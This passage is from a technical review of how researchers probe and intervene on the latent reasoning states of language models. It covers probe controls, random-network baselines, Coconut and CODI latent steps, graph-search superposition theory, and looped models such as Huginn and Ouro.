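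The method needs some adaptation for latent steps. Words recur, so a probe that memorises their random labels can succeed on new sentences. A maths question normally appears only once, so if each question had its own random label, even a probe that had memorised every label it saw would score at chance on new questions. The evaluator therefore has to attach the labels to something that recurs, such as the first number in the question.

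*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on hidden states from written reasoning to predict whether patching in a state will recover the correct answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. To test for this, one control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect something about the individual state besides its position.

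Selectivity also has problems. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.5% on the control task's random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. By selectivity it looked like the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on which word is present, and hidden states contain that information, so success on the control task need not come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has one label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

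An alternative is to measure how much effort the probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits required to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule uses more bits, even if it is just as accurate. They report that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't depend on careful tuning of the probe.

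### Removing what the probe found

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the decoded information. Han and colleagues cite Belinkov's 2022 review of probing classifiers for the point that decodability, selectivity and causal relevance are separate properties, and that no single probe result establishes all three.

*Amnesic probing* tests whether a language model uses a property that a probe can detect in its representations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property such as part of speech from the representations and checked whether the model's word predictions changed. They found that a probe's high accuracy didn't mean the model used the property.

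For a single probe direction w, the removal is

h ← h − ((w · h)/(w · w)) w

Removing the direction a probe uses to read a property leaves the rest of the state unchanged. A new probe may find the same property along another direction, so the evaluator repeats the removal until linear probes fail. Removing the same number of random directions gives the baseline.

To test the StrategyQA probe, the evaluator would remove its Yes–No direction from h_3, let the model recompute everything afterwards, and count how many answers change. If removing random directions changed just as many, the probe would have found something the model doesn't rely on, at least at that step. The sensitive-direction experiments by Aswal and colleagues start instead from directions that affect the model's error, so they find what matters to the answer but don't show what those directions mean. Comparing the two sets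 of directions on one model would show whether what a probe reads overlaps with what the model uses.

As with overwriting, an unchanged answer wouldn't prove that the information was idle, because the model may have a backup.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

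Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. They use "dead salmon" narrowly, for cases where an analysis returns an explanation even though the system is known to lack the relevant mechanism. To demonstrate this, they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

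Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations, so Méloux and colleagues call this the easy case. A result is harder to dismiss when it is well above chance but no better than the same analysis gives on a random network. Such results can arise because even random weights turn different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors go with praise even though the network has computed nothing about sentiment.

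They recommend repeating each analysis on networks with random weights and comparing the results. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. They also suggest comparisons that take less compute, such as shuffling the labels, resetting one block of the network, or rotating the states at random. The right comparison depends on the readout. Random rotation is useless for testing a linear probe, because the probe can undo it by rotating its own weights. Vocabulary projection uses a fixed output matrix, so a random rotation should destroy any genuine match.

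Beating a random network is an easy test to pass, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that the states hold something the model learned in training, but the model could have learned it from ordinary language training or practice with written equations. A claim about latent reasoning needs a comparison with a trained model that lacks the latent mechanism.

### Search-like patterns without feedback

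Aswal and colleagues made that comparison for two well-known claims about latent reasoning. (Maxime Peyrard is an author of both this paper and the dead-salmon one, so the two are not independent.)

The first claim comes from Hao and colleagues, who thought that Coconut searches the ProsQA network by keeping several routes open and then narrowing them down. To measure this, Aswal and colleagues stopped the model after k latent steps, supplied the word "Every", and calculated the probability of each category that the search could have reached by then:

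p(category) = Π_i p(token_i | context, "Every", earlier tokens of the category)

For k = 1 these are the categories one link from the starting point, for k = 2 those two links away, and so on. With no latent steps, they also used the categories one link away. They recorded how evenly the probability was spread, how much of it went to categories that lead to the target, and how often the highest-scoring category led to the target. The table gives the last measure, in percent, for GPT-2.

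| Model | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 63.8 | 65.1 | 63.2 | 85.2 | 92.9 |
| Pause-token control | 65.1 | 64.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 97.3 |
| Perturbed-curriculum control | 90.7 | 90.7 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 70.9 |
| CODI | 64.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| GPT-2 without task training | 81.3 | 68.8 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 57.7 |

Accuracy rises as expected for Coconut, but it also rises for the pause-token control, which feeds no state back. The evenness of the probability distribution also falls in both, from 0.43 to 0.14 for Coconut and from 0.51 to 0.13 for the control, where 1 is perfectly even. Accuracy falls for the perturbed-curriculum model, which does feed its states back. Feedback is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the pattern. Coconut and the pause-token control show the same match on Llama-3.2-1B.

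The measurement method may explain much of the rise. Only the columns for 0 and 1 steps use the same categories, and Coconut barely changes between them. Each further latent step is scored on a different set of categories, one link deeper. ProsQA's paths are three to six steps long, so from the third step the set can include the target, which Coconut already favours before it takes any latent steps. Scoring the same categories at every k would separate progress in the search from the effect of changing the categories.

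The models also show little sign of maintaining several possible routes at once. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, the categories' combined probability rounds to 0.00 at 0 and 1 steps, so the early "spread" covers almost no probability. Across the models, the total probability of all the categories stays close to the total for those that lead to the target, which leaves little for competing routes.

### Readable arithmetic without latent training

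The second claim is that CODI uses its latent states as a scratchpad, storing intermediate results as it goes. Aswal and colleagues projected the state at each latent position onto the vocabulary, including the one at the begin marker, and measured three things:

- The *hit rate* is the share of states that project to an intermediate result from the reference solution.
- *Step alignment* requires the first state to match the first written step, the second state the second step, and so on.
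- The *superposition rate* is the share of states that project to at least two different intermediate results.

They forced latent positions into the run for models without latent training. The hit rates below cover all seven positions, and both columns are percentages.

| Model | GPT-2, hit rate | GPT-2, accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, hit rate | Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 | 30.2 | 44.6 |
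| Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 | 72.5 | 33.2 |
| Pause-token control | 62.1 | 26.4 | 58.2 | 26.8 |
| Perturbed-curriculum control | 42.1 | 30.8 | 9.0 | 51.7 |
| Written reasoning only | 28.2 | 41.9 | 27.4 | 53.3 |
| No task training | 0.4 | 1.4 | 30.7 | 7.7 |

On GPT-2, the pause-token control has the most readable states and the lowest accuracy of any model trained on the task. On Llama, a model with no training on the task has about the same hit rate as CODI. Many hits may therefore be unrelated to solving the problem. Some could be numbers copied from the question that happen to equal an intermediate result.

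CODI's hit rate on GPT-2 alternates between high and low at the first four positions (75.1%, 0.5%, 73.0% and 0.4%). The GPT-2 model trained only on written reasoning has a weaker version of the same pattern (51.6%, 7.1%, 40.6% and 10.3%), although it never learned to use latent positions. The pattern therefore may not mean that CODI alternates between storing a result and doing something else. On Llama, CODI's alternation disappears. Aswal and colleagues suggest that the alternation could come from training on written solutions or from the way the test works.

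They also found that step alignment falls steeply along the sequence, which they take as evidence against an orderly scratchpad. This argument is weaker because few problems have enough steps to match the later positions, so some of the fall is probably built into the measure. Step alignment is also lower when a model leaves a gap between results, even if they are in the right order. In Walt's problem, CODI's first state gives 24 and its third gives 28, but the third state counts as a miss because 28 is the second written result.

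*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a fairer rule that only requires every intermediate result to appear in order. The paper's model, which has a separate decoder for turning latent thoughts into text, meets this rule on about half of the questions. To test whether the answer follows the decoded reasoning, the paper pairs each question with a twin edited to change an intermediate value. The decoded thoughts usually show the twin's value, and the answer agrees with them far more often than in the comparison models. But if the model can read the edited question, the thoughts and the answer could both change without one causing the other. Copying the twin's latent states into the original run would test for this.

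Both case studies show that a readable pattern is not enough to infer a mechanism that depends on feedback. The models may still use the readable numbers. The pause-token control can also calculate at its thought positions, by attending to the question. Patching experiments on CODI suggest that the answer does depend on some stored results, but the controls show that the projections alone can't establish this.

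### When a readout finds nothing

A failed readout is weak evidence that the information is missing from the state. The state may hold it in a form that the readout can't use. For example, a number may span several tokens, or a linear probe may read only one position when the information is spread over many.

Han and colleagues dealt with this by planting a signal. They added a known direction for the final answer to the hidden states and checked whether their reader could find it. The check has the form

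h ← h + ε v_c,

where v_c is the direction that stands for answer c and ε is the dose. Their reader recovered the planted answer at a tenth of the full dose, so it wasn't blind to that direction. It could still be insensitive to the model's own final-answer signal, because the model might represent its answer in some other way.

A readout test can also fail because the sample is too small. At the 353 positions in the main test on Qwen3.5-4B, the reader found the final answer 3.5 points more often than guessing would, too small a margin to pass the threshold. On a larger set of 883, a margin of 4.5 points did pass. The comparison isn't exact, because some positions in the larger set came after the model had named the answer. Still, an evaluator with only the first result could easily have reported that the answer was absent.

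In another experiment, Han and colleagues drew no conclusion from the probe for the next candidate because it didn't train reliably. Monet's failure to answer from latent states alone could be similarly inconclusive, because the model may never have learned to handle that kind of input.

### What probes are still good for

Probes are still useful. They take little compute, since an evaluator can save the hidden states once and train many probes on them, whereas every intervention needs a new run of the model. They also help narrow down where to intervene. Chang and colleagues compared latent vectors with the matching written steps and found that the top projected token appeared in the right step 38% of the time, more often than a random baseline. They then edited individual vectors and raised accuracy slightly. Their description of the vectors as "faithful, compressed encodings" of the reasoning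 is stronger than a comparison with a random baseline can support, but the probes did lead to edits that changed answers.

Some probes, such as the 50 position-controlled ones, also pass strict controls. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their requirements because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses. It becomes a problem when a paper reports such a hypothesis as a finding.

The controls an evaluator needs depend on the claim:

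| Claim | Minimum control |
|---|---|
| k latent steps are enough for the answer | Stop at k = 0, and repeat the test at k with average states |
| The answer became readable at step k | The same probe on the last question position |
| The latent states alone hold the answer | Hide the question from the answer positions |
| The probe found the model's decision | A second probe for the next word, where that differs from the answer |
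| The information is in the state and not in the probe | A control task with labels that recur, or a much simpler probe |
| Training put the information there | The same analysis on a network with random weights |
| Feedback between steps produces the pattern | A pause-token model with the same training |
| The model uses what the probe found | Remove or replace it, and compare with random directions |
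| The state does not hold the information | A planted signal and a second kind of readout |

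## Checking the measurements on problems with a known number of steps

Synthetic problems let an evaluator compare the number of latent steps a model needs with the number of operations the question requires. The experimenter writes the rule that generates each question, so they know every intermediate result and how many times the rule applies. On GSM8K or CommonsenseQA, nobody knows how many operations a question requires, so an evaluator can't say whether a measured minimum of three latent steps is high or low.

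A model that solves ten-step problems after one latent step did most of the computation outside that step, used a shorter method or guessed. If it needs six latent steps for a two-step problem, most of those steps may be unnecessary, or the model may be unable to answer from an unfamiliar position.

### A graph and a chain of arithmetic, by hand

ProsQA questions are graph problems written as sentences, such as this small example: "Rex is a mip and a tov. Every mip is a sull, every tov is a brin, every brin is a gorp, and every lat is a zeb. Is Rex a gorp or a zeb?"

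| Links followed from Rex | New categories reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | mip, tov |
| 2 | sull, brin |
| 3 | gorp |

A breadth-first search follows all the open links at once and reaches the answer in three rounds. A depth-first search follows one route at a time. If it tries mip first, it hits a dead end at sull, goes back to Rex and follows five links in all.

Some methods need fewer than three rounds, though. Working backwards from zeb takes only two lookups, because lat is the only category that leads to zeb, and nothing leads to lat. Guessing takes no lookups and is right half the time.

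The arithmetic chains that Liang and Pan gave to CODI follow the rule

s_1 = x_1, s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1 (mod 50),

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. For the numbers 6, 9, 4 and 7, the three steps are:

- 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5
- 5 × 4 + 1 = 21
- 21 × 7 + 1 = 148, which leaves 48

Each step seems to need the result of the one before. But multiplying out the brackets gives

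s_4 = x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_3x_4 + x_4 + 1 (mod 50).

A model could calculate 6 × 9 (which leaves 4) and 4 × 7 = 28 at the same time. It could then multiply the two results to get 112 (which leaves 12) and add 12 + 28 + 7 + 1 to get 48. This takes two rounds of multiplication instead of three, and the intermediate results 5 and 21 never appear. The saving is greater on longer problems, since a model that merged neighbouring steps in pairs could reduce 31 steps to one in five rounds.

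Some chains can be solved in far fewer steps than they appear to need. If the last two numbers are 10 and 5, the answer is 6 whatever value s came before them, because 5 × (10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6. The known number of steps is only the number the obvious method takes, so a measured minimum below it isn't necessarily an error.

### How many latent steps the theory requires

For graph problems, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can carry out a breadth-first search in its latent states. They chose the weights by hand so that the state after c latent steps is

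h_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ_{v ∈ V_c} u_v

V_c is the set of nodes within c links of the start, |V_c| is the number of nodes in it, and u_v is the embedding of node v. The state is a *superposition*, a single vector that holds several nodes. In Rex's graph, h_1 contains Rex, mip and tov, each with weight 1/√3, or 0.58. h_3 contains six nodes, including gorp but not zeb, each with weight 0.41.

Each latent step extends the set by one link:

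1. The first layer copies the start and end node of every link in the question to the marker token that closes that link.
2. In the second layer, the current state attends to every link whose start node it already contains, and adds the end nodes.
3. A filter removes weak traces of other tokens and gives all the nodes in the set equal weight.

After the last latent step, the network uses an answer marker to compare how strongly the two candidates are present. In Rex's graph, neither candidate is present after two steps, so the network can't choose until after the third, when it picks gorp.

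The theorem guarantees a correct answer once the number of latent steps exceeds the graph's *diameter*, which is the greatest number of links in any shortest route between two connected nodes. Zhu and colleagues summarise this as D steps for a graph of diameter D. A particular question may need fewer steps, because the search only has to reach the correct candidate.

Written reasoning names one node at a time. For transformers with a fixed number of layers, the best known result uses on the order of n² written steps for a graph of n nodes. ProsQA graphs have 23 nodes on average, so n² is 529, compared with at most six latent steps, although the actual number of written steps also depends on a constant factor. The gap may also be smaller because nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave that proof to future work. ProsQA's written solutions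 have only three to six steps because they list just the correct path, and the hard part is choosing that path without exploring the others.

The theorem gives an upper bound for one set of weights. It doesn't establish how many latent steps a trained model needs, because a trained model may use a different method and have more layers. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so it can follow several links while it reads the question, before its first latent step. If it joins known routes end to end, the distance covered doubles each round, so three rounds cover eight links, more than any ProsQA question needs. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer can solve such problems if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The theory is therefore compatible with the finding that fine-tuned models solve ProsQA with no latent steps.

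The construction also assumes that all token embeddings are at right angles to one another, which requires vectors with at least as many entries as there are tokens. GPT-2's states have 768 entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Nearly perpendicular embeddings would need fewer entries, but the nodes in a superposition would then interfere with one another.

### A small model that learns something similar

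To test whether a model learns this solution in training, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch on ProsQA questions with three or four links, giving each node its own token. The model was almost always correct. Two-layer models with written reasoning or no reasoning solved about 75%, and a 12-layer model with written reasoning solved 83%.

They then measured each latent step's attention to the links in the question, summed over the attention heads. The *frontier* is the set of nodes that the search has just reached.

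| Links in the question | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start node not yet reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Start node reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Start node on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The model attends mainly to reachable links, as the theory predicts, but not equally to all of them. By step 4, a link on the correct path gets almost four times the attention of the average frontier link. The model seems to search broadly while increasingly favouring the correct path.

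The model was trained to predict the i-th node on the correct path after i latent steps, which may explain the preference. Zhu and colleagues trained another version to predict a random frontier node instead, and it reached similar accuracy with similar latent states. Training on random targets directly rewards a model for spreading its probability. The original version is better evidence because it saw only correct paths in training and still gave other frontier nodes more weight than nodes outside the frontier.

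*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers a reason for this. In a simplified two-layer transformer, the measure of how strongly the model searches locally stays bounded during training, which lets the model balance exploring several routes against exploiting one. The analysis supports the result for small models trained on graphs, but doesn't cover pretrained language models that already have other ways to solve the problem.

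### Known intermediate results in CODI

Liang and Pan used arithmetic chains for which every correct intermediate result is known, so they could compare CODI's latent states with the complete list. A two-step problem has only one intermediate result, and in their three-layer model it was readable at all six latent positions. Vocabulary projection gave it an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71, depending on the position, and linear probes recovered it almost every time, compared with one time in 50 for guessing. An evaluator who counted readable positions would have counted six latent steps for a single operation.

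Liang and Pan tested individual positions by copying a state from one question into another with a different intermediate result. Copying the state at the begin marker made the model give the source question's answer 90.1% of the time. The rate was 80.1% at latent position 1 and 71.5% at position 2, but only 0.5% at position 5, so the early positions evidently carry the intermediate result. Liang and Pan conclude that this task needs fewer than six latent steps.

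The last number affects the answer without passing through the latent positions. When it was doubled, copying the original states into the latent positions restored none of the correct answers, while copying the original state into the answer position after the second layer restored all of them. The model therefore does the last operation after the latent phase, so a fair comparison would be between its number of latent steps and one less than the number of operations in the problem.

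In three-step problems, both intermediate results became readable in the right order, the first early in the latent phase and the second near the end marker. The patching results were consistent with this order. Copying in the original states worked best at the early latent positions for the first two numbers, at the end marker for the third, and at the answer position for the fourth. Even on these problems, where CODI seems to work step by step, latent steps and operations do not match one to one.

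With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. In a five-step problem, for example, the third result was readable early in the latent phase and the fourth towards the end. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in problems with 31 steps, whether the model had one latent step or 20, and with two to seven layers. The late results disappeared when they removed both the distillation loss and the teacher's training on written steps, but not when they removed only distillation.

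### Why a long chain may need few steps

Liang and Pan's explanation is that many long chains can be compressed. Multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30 (mod 50), so the rest of the calculation is the same for either value. In general, if the largest common factor of x and the modulus is d, multiplying by x merges the possible values in groups of d. Only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers share no factor above 1 with 50, so the chance that the last three multipliers all keep every value distinct is 7%. The answer therefore often depends mainly on the last few numbers.

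A prime modulus never merges values, so the model must track the whole chain. The table gives accuracy for chains of up to 32 numbers, averaged over all lengths. The second column follows from the moduli.

| Modulus | Multipliers that merge no values | Written reasoning | No reasoning | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 34% | 100.0% | 45.6% | 91.1% |
| 45 | 55% | 100.0% | 39.9% | 67.1% |
| 50 | 41% | 100.0% | 25.8% | 44.0% |
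| 49 | 88% | 100.0% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| 46 | 49% | 93.6% | 5.9% | 16.7% |
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 100.0% | 5.4% | 8.7% |

CODI's accuracy with 41 is about what a model that can do a single step would get. If all lengths count equally, a model that solved only chains of one or two numbers and guessed the rest would score 8.5%.

The difference between prime and composite moduli looks more gradual in the table than the sharp split Liang and Pan describe. CODI also does badly with the composite moduli 46 and 49. With 46, about half the multipliers keep all values distinct, and nearly all the others merge values only in pairs, so less information is lost than with 48. Results may also vary between training runs, since the model with written reasoning unexpectedly scored only 28.7% with the prime modulus 43.

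A second task, which doesn't use modular arithmetic, also provides evidence of compression. Liang and Pan had the model apply a sequence of lookup tables, drawn from a fixed set of eight, that each turn one of 50 states into another. They varied the share of tables that keep all states distinct. On five-step problems, the intermediate results appeared in order in CODI's latent states when every table merged states. When only some tables merged states, mainly the late results appeared, and when none did, the trace collapsed. These problems all had the same nominal length, so length alone doesn't determine how much of the chain appears in the latent states.

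Missing intermediate results still don't prove that the model skipped the work. It may have multiplied pairs of numbers, as in the worked example, and so never produced the values that the readout looks for. Testing the latent states for pairwise products as well as the expected results would be a useful check. The model may also have done the work before the latent phase. When Liang and Pan trained an ordinary three-layer transformer on answers alone, each intermediate result in five-step problems became readable at the position of the next number in the question. In a five-layer version, this signal almost disappeared.

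### The dispute over search in latent states

Hao and colleagues claim that Coconut searches in parallel, based on what it writes when an evaluator switches it back to text. In one ProsQA example, Alex belongs to four categories, including lempus and grimpus. At the first reasoning step, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to lempus. At the next, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, a category reached through grimpus. A greedy search would have continued from lempus, so Hao and colleagues infer that the model had kept grimpus as a candidate. Over the whole test set, the model also spread its probability more widely among its top three candidates at the first step than at the second.

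This is good evidence that the model's written continuation is undecided at first and becomes firmer, but weak evidence that the latent steps find the answer. Hao and colleagues also tested a version with pause tokens in place of latent states, which scored 96.6% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% for Coconut. They suggest that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on this task.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe dispute the claim because their models almost always gave the same answer on ProsQA when stopped before the first latent step. Narrowing across the latent steps therefore doesn't show that those steps found the answer. Aswal and colleagues also saw similar narrowing in a control without feedback. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result shows that these models don't need latent search, but they allow that a model may still search while it reads the question or during a full run.

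In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether the disagreement comes from pretraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models with Coconut, and trained other GPT-2-style models from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA with a 40-symbol vocabulary.

| Model | With latent steps | Without latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
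| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

They also projected the latent states onto the vocabulary and compared the probabilities of the correct next node, its wrong neighbours and the final target, which is the answer. In fine-tuned GPT-2, the target dominated from the start. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, the correct next node was the most probable at the intermediate steps, but the wrong neighbours kept a substantial share of the probability. Zhu and colleagues studied a model of this second kind, so their evidence of search and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's evidence that search is unnecessary can both be right.

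The drops in accuracy in the lower half of the table overstate what the latent steps contribute. Guessing between the two candidate answers would score 50%, so a model that scores 13.8% is probably naming a node that is neither candidate. This would fit its training, which taught it to predict an intermediate node when it had taken only some of its latent steps. For the fine-tuned models, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities of the two candidates. Doing the same for the other models would show how much of the drop comes from losing the search.

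The two groups also differ in more than pretraining. The fine-tuned models learned from full written solutions with a normal vocabulary, while the others had one symbol per node and learned to predict one node at a time. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues partly controlled for this by training a model from scratch on written solutions before its latent training, and its probability still spread over several neighbours. Model size doesn't explain the contrast, since the 12-layer model has the same depth and width as GPT-2.

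They suggest that ordinary language training trains a model to favour one token strongly in its last layers, which produce the state that Coconut feeds back. When they gave the pretrained model Pythia-1B an equal mixture of random token embeddings, its predictions stayed uncertain until the final layers, then narrowed sharply. With random weights, they stayed uncertain throughout. The narrowing developed gradually during pretraining and persisted in GPT-2 after Coconut training. This is a plausible cause, but a random mixture of tokens is an unusual input, and a state that strongly favours one token can still hold weaker information about others.

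A model trained from scratch doesn't necessarily use its latent steps. A model with about 15 million parameters, two layers and 768 entries per state averaged 96.0% with latent steps and 30.9% without them. A model of the same size with 12 layers and 320 entries per state scored 72.4% with them and 70.0% without them. No model with 64 entries or fewer scored above 68.3%, whatever its depth. These results fit the theory's requirement that a state have room to store several nodes at once. But 320 entries should be plenty for 40 symbols, so the deep, narrow models may also be harder to train.

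The spread over neighbours has a simpler explanation than parallel search. A model that can't yet tell which neighbour leads to the target should divide its probability among them, even if it will follow only one. An intervention could distinguish these explanations. In Rex's graph, an evaluator would remove the component for mip from h_1 and let the model continue. If the model searches in parallel, sull should disappear from h_2 while brin remains. Removing tov instead should eliminate brin and prevent the model from finding gorp.

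## Looped models and budgets chosen per question

Coconut and CODI gain extra computation by adding thought positions to the sequence. A *looped* or *depth-recurrent* model instead runs the same block of layers several times over the existing positions. Its budget is the number of loops, and each loop replaces a position's state rather than adding a new position.

### Two looped models

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. A two-layer prelude P encodes the text x, a four-layer block R runs r times, and a two-layer coda C turns the last state into probabilities p for the next token:

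e = P(x)

s_0 = random noise

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s_r)

With r = 32, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The block receives e again in every loop. During training, the number of loops varies at random around a mean of 32.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro. (This is a different group from the one that proved the superposition theorem.) Ouro runs its whole stack of 24 or 48 layers up to four times and receives the input only at the start. It is trained to predict the next token after every loop.

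### How the two tests carry over

To test sufficiency, the evaluator stops the model after r loops and decodes the state through the final layers, which requires no end marker. To test necessity, the evaluator overwrites the state after loop r and lets the remaining loops run.

In Coconut, the answer can attend directly to h_1, even after five more steps. In a looped model, each loop receives only the states from the previous loop, so s_r can affect the next token only through later loops. The model therefore can't fall back on an earlier loop's state, though it can still fall back on another position in the text.

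In Huginn, overwriting the state at every position with fresh noise has the same effect as stopping early. If the evaluator does this after loop 8 of 32, the remaining 24 loops are a new 24-loop run, because the block has no input indicating which loop it is in. The flip rate then measures how often 24 loops and 32 loops give different answers, and provides no information about loop 8. To test what a particular state holds, the evaluator would have to copy in a state from another question, ideally at one position. In Ouro, overwriting every position would erase the question, because the model never receives it again.

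Zhu, Wang and colleagues say they could not manipulate Ouro's latent process, so they observed how its answers changed between loops. The model judged whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from the website Quora meant the same thing. Its answers after loops 2 and 4 agreed on only 361 pairs. The researchers see this as a sign of faithful reasoning, because later loops revise the answer. But two unrelated, evenly split sets of yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. Agreement of 36% suggests a change in how often the model answered yes overall. If it answered yes to 90% of pairs after loop 2 and 30% after loop 4, and the two sets of answers were otherwise unrelated, they would agree 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. The share of yes answers after each loop would show whether this happened.

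### Accuracy against the number of loops

The table shows Huginn's accuracy on SciQ (science exam questions), MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage). Guessing would score 25% on each.

| Loops | SciQ | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 23.6% | 29.3% |
| 4 | 84.8% | 23.3% | 36.1% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 24.9% | 45.1% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 29.2% | 48.7% |
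| 32 | 93.5% | 31.4% | 65.2% |

SciQ scores level off early, while MMLU scores barely rise above guessing until 16 loops. The jump on HellaSwag between 16 and 32 loops conflicts with a chart in the same paper, where the score at eight loops is close to its peak. Evaluators can score HellaSwag with or without a correction for answer length, and the last row may use a different scoring method from the rows above.

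The number of useful loops also depends on how many worked examples the prompt contains. On the harder part of ARC, another set of science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 with one example, and 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

Varying the number of loops during training better prepares a model for early exits, but not at every depth. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn that passes through the block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, this version scored 73.2% on SciQ, while the looped model scored 80.6% with 32 loops and 54.1% when stopped after one. Stopping after one loop lowered the looped model's score by 26.5 points, whereas training without loops gave a score only 7.4 points lower. The looped model was trained with a mean of 32 loops, so its training almost never included passes with just one.

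A model that wasn't trained to exit early can fail completely when it does. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that Nanbeige-4.2-3B's performance fell to zero when it stopped after one loop instead of its usual two.

Ouro's results include runs with more than its usual four loops. The "Thinking" versions received further training on written solutions and write out their reasoning on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science and mathematics problems.

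| Loops | 1.4B base, CommonsenseQA | 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.6% | 2.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 59.7% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 75.4% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 74.9% | 69.5% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 73.6% | 66.8% | 39.3% |

Going from four loops to eight lowers the base model's score on CommonsenseQA by 2 points and the larger Thinking model's score on OlympiadBench by 37. Small errors probably build up over a long written solution, since the model uses the same number of loops for every token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained Ouro with eight loops for the first 3 trillion of its 7.7 trillion tokens, then switched to four because training was unstable. They call loops 5 to 8 extrapolation, but the model may have lost an earlier ability to use them.

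Huginn holds up better beyond its usual depth, but its loops don't replace written reasoning. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told it to give only the final answer on GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, a gain of about 24 of the 1,319 questions, then stayed between 4.6% and 4.9% up to 256 loops. With written reasoning, the model scored 24.9%, or 38.1% with more lenient answer extraction. On arithmetic, Huginn's loops therefore help mainly by improving each written token.

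### One loop, two opposite pictures

Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results in Huginn's states. They read the state after each of the block's four layers, both by vocabulary projection and with a "coda lens", which runs the state through the two coda layers before projecting it.

| State read | Vocabulary projection | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After layers 1 and 2 | Often numbers | Almost no numbers |
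| After layer 4 | Almost no numbers | Nearly all numbers |

On one arithmetic question, plain projection of a layer-4 state gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same state. This makes sense because the coda normally receives only the output of layer 4. The coda lens after layer 4 is the natural choice for a sufficiency test, since the model would use the coda there if it stopped. After any other layer, the coda gets an input it was not trained on.

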